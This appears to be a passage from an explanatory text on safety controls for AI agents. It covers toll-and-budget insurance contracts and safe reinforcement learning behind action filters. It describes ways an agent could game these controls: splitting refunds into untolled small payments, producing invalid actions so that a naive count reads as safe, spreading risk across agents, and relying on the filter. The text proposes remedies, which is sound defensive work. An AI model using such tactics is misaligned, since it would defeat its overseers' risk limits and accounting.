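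Chen mainly measures risk as (1/γ) ln E[exp(γ × loss)], which gives extra weight to large losses. Suppose a payment has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and γ is 0.05 per thousand dollars. The expected loss is $1,000, but the risk is about $18,100. If the default is a harmless draft, the toll is the full $18,100. If the operator could instead choose a default payment with a 0.9% chance of the same loss, the toll would drop to about $1,200, although the first payment would be just as dangerous.

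Each contract also has a budget. The system estimates a cautious upper limit on an action's toll and carries out the action only if the remaining budget covers that limit. Otherwise it uses the safe default, blocks the action or asks a person. If the probability that all the upper limits hold is at least 1 − δ, the total toll stays within the budget with at least that probability.

Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026) sorts actions into seven classes and gives each class a default. Payments above a set cap become drafts for a person to approve, and the cap doesn't rise with the remaining budget. Small payments, additions to records and read-only actions carry no toll. Testers should examine these actions closely, because an agent could split a large refund into many small ones. Chen proves that splitting doesn't lower the total toll within one account, but this protects only against splitting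 actions that carry a toll, so a contract also needs a limit on the sum of small payments that carry none.

In a live test on a real database, three language models proposed actions under the same contract. At a low budget, the system prevented all losses, though the models differed in how often they proposed further risky actions after a refusal. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold across four settings, so a budget that suits one task is a poor guide to what another needs.

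Fixing the default leaves other ways to game the contract. In Chen's *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), one model produced about 36% of its actions in an invalid format. The system never executed them, so a simple count would make this model look unusually safe. If invalid actions carry no charge, an operator gains from using an unreliable model whenever the avoided toll exceeds the value of the lost work plus the cost of the failure. Chen proposes charging a fee of at least the average toll for each invalid action.

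The same paper deals with operators who spread risk over several agents. Suppose the toll in dollars is the square of the total refunded, measured in thousands of dollars. One agent that refunds $10,000 incurs a toll of $100, while ten agents with separate accounts that refund $1,000 each incur $10 in total. Chen's contract applies the toll to the combined total for all agents under common control, which brings it back to $100. This only works if the insurer can tell which agents belong together, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent in general. A company can at least record which programs its agent started, which is much easier than recognising every machine that might act for the agent.

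Chen stresses that a contract can be hard to game and still permit unsafe behaviour. The safe default needs the same tests for harm as any other inaction policy.

### Learning behind a filter

A run-time filter can keep every action safe while the learned policy learns to propose unsafe ones. In the earlier braking example, the least strict filter limits the car's acceleration to 1.2 m/s² when the obstacle is 45 m away. Whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 2 m/s², the filter sends 1.2. The car's motion and the reward are the same for both proposals, so the reward doesn't favor the one closer to the safe limit.

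Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Many learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the future reward of each action, then move the policy towards actions it rates more highly. An accurate critic gives 1.5 and 2 m/s² the same value, so its slope there is zero and it doesn't move the policy towards gentle braking, even if that would earn the most reward. With several controls, such as steering and speed, the policy can still learn to move along the boundary of the safe set, but not towards it.

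Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only the value of each state, the training updates are identical too.

The two designs differ for algorithms that always choose the same action in a given state. If the filter is part of the environment, an imperfect critic may leave some gradient in the missing direction, whereas making the filter part of the policy always removes that direction from the gradient, regardless of the critic's quality. In a demonstration of the environment design on a simulated quadrotor, 50 updates never brought the policy's own action into the safe set, although the best action was safe.

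The usual remedy is to charge the policy for each correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − safe action)²

With w = 1, the penalty is now 0.64 for the proposal of 2 m/s² and 0.09 for the proposal of 1.5 m/s², so the learner can distinguish them. If the filter is part of the policy, designers can add this penalty directly to the training loss at each step, but this only pushes proposals to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict future penalties, which can move the policy well inside the safe set.

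They compared these methods on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each. The table summarises the results.

| Task | Better design without a remedy, fixed actions | Better remedy with the filter in the policy, fixed actions | Effect of the penalty, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | About equal | Penalty critic | Clear improvement |
| Balancing a quadrotor | Filter in the environment | Penalty critic | Clear improvement |
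| Managing a building's energy | Filter in the environment | Penalty critic | Slight improvement |
| Steering round obstacles | Filter in the environment | Charge at each step | Slightly worse |

The obstacle task is different because the shortest path runs along the edge of the safe set, so the policy gains little from staying well inside it. For policies with fixed actions, the better remedy with the filter in the policy always did at least as well as a penalty with the filter in the environment. However, training took 3 to 12 times as long. The main results use the best of four values of w for each method. With the filter in the environment, a large w could make performance on the pendulum much worse.

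A policy that relies on its filter is a problem when the filter fails. Suppose a software fault disables the filter in one control period out of 10,000, independently of what the policy does. If the policy proposes an unsafe action in one period out of 1,000, an unsafe action gets through once in ten million periods. If it proposes an unsafe action in half of all periods, one gets through once in 20,000 periods, which is 500 times as often. The two systems would look equally safe in any test where the filter worked.

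Testers can check how much a policy relies on the filter by recording how often the filter intervenes and how large its corrections are, then running the policy in simulation with the filter switched off. They should repeat this after each round of training, because a policy can start to rely more on the filter while its reward keeps improving.
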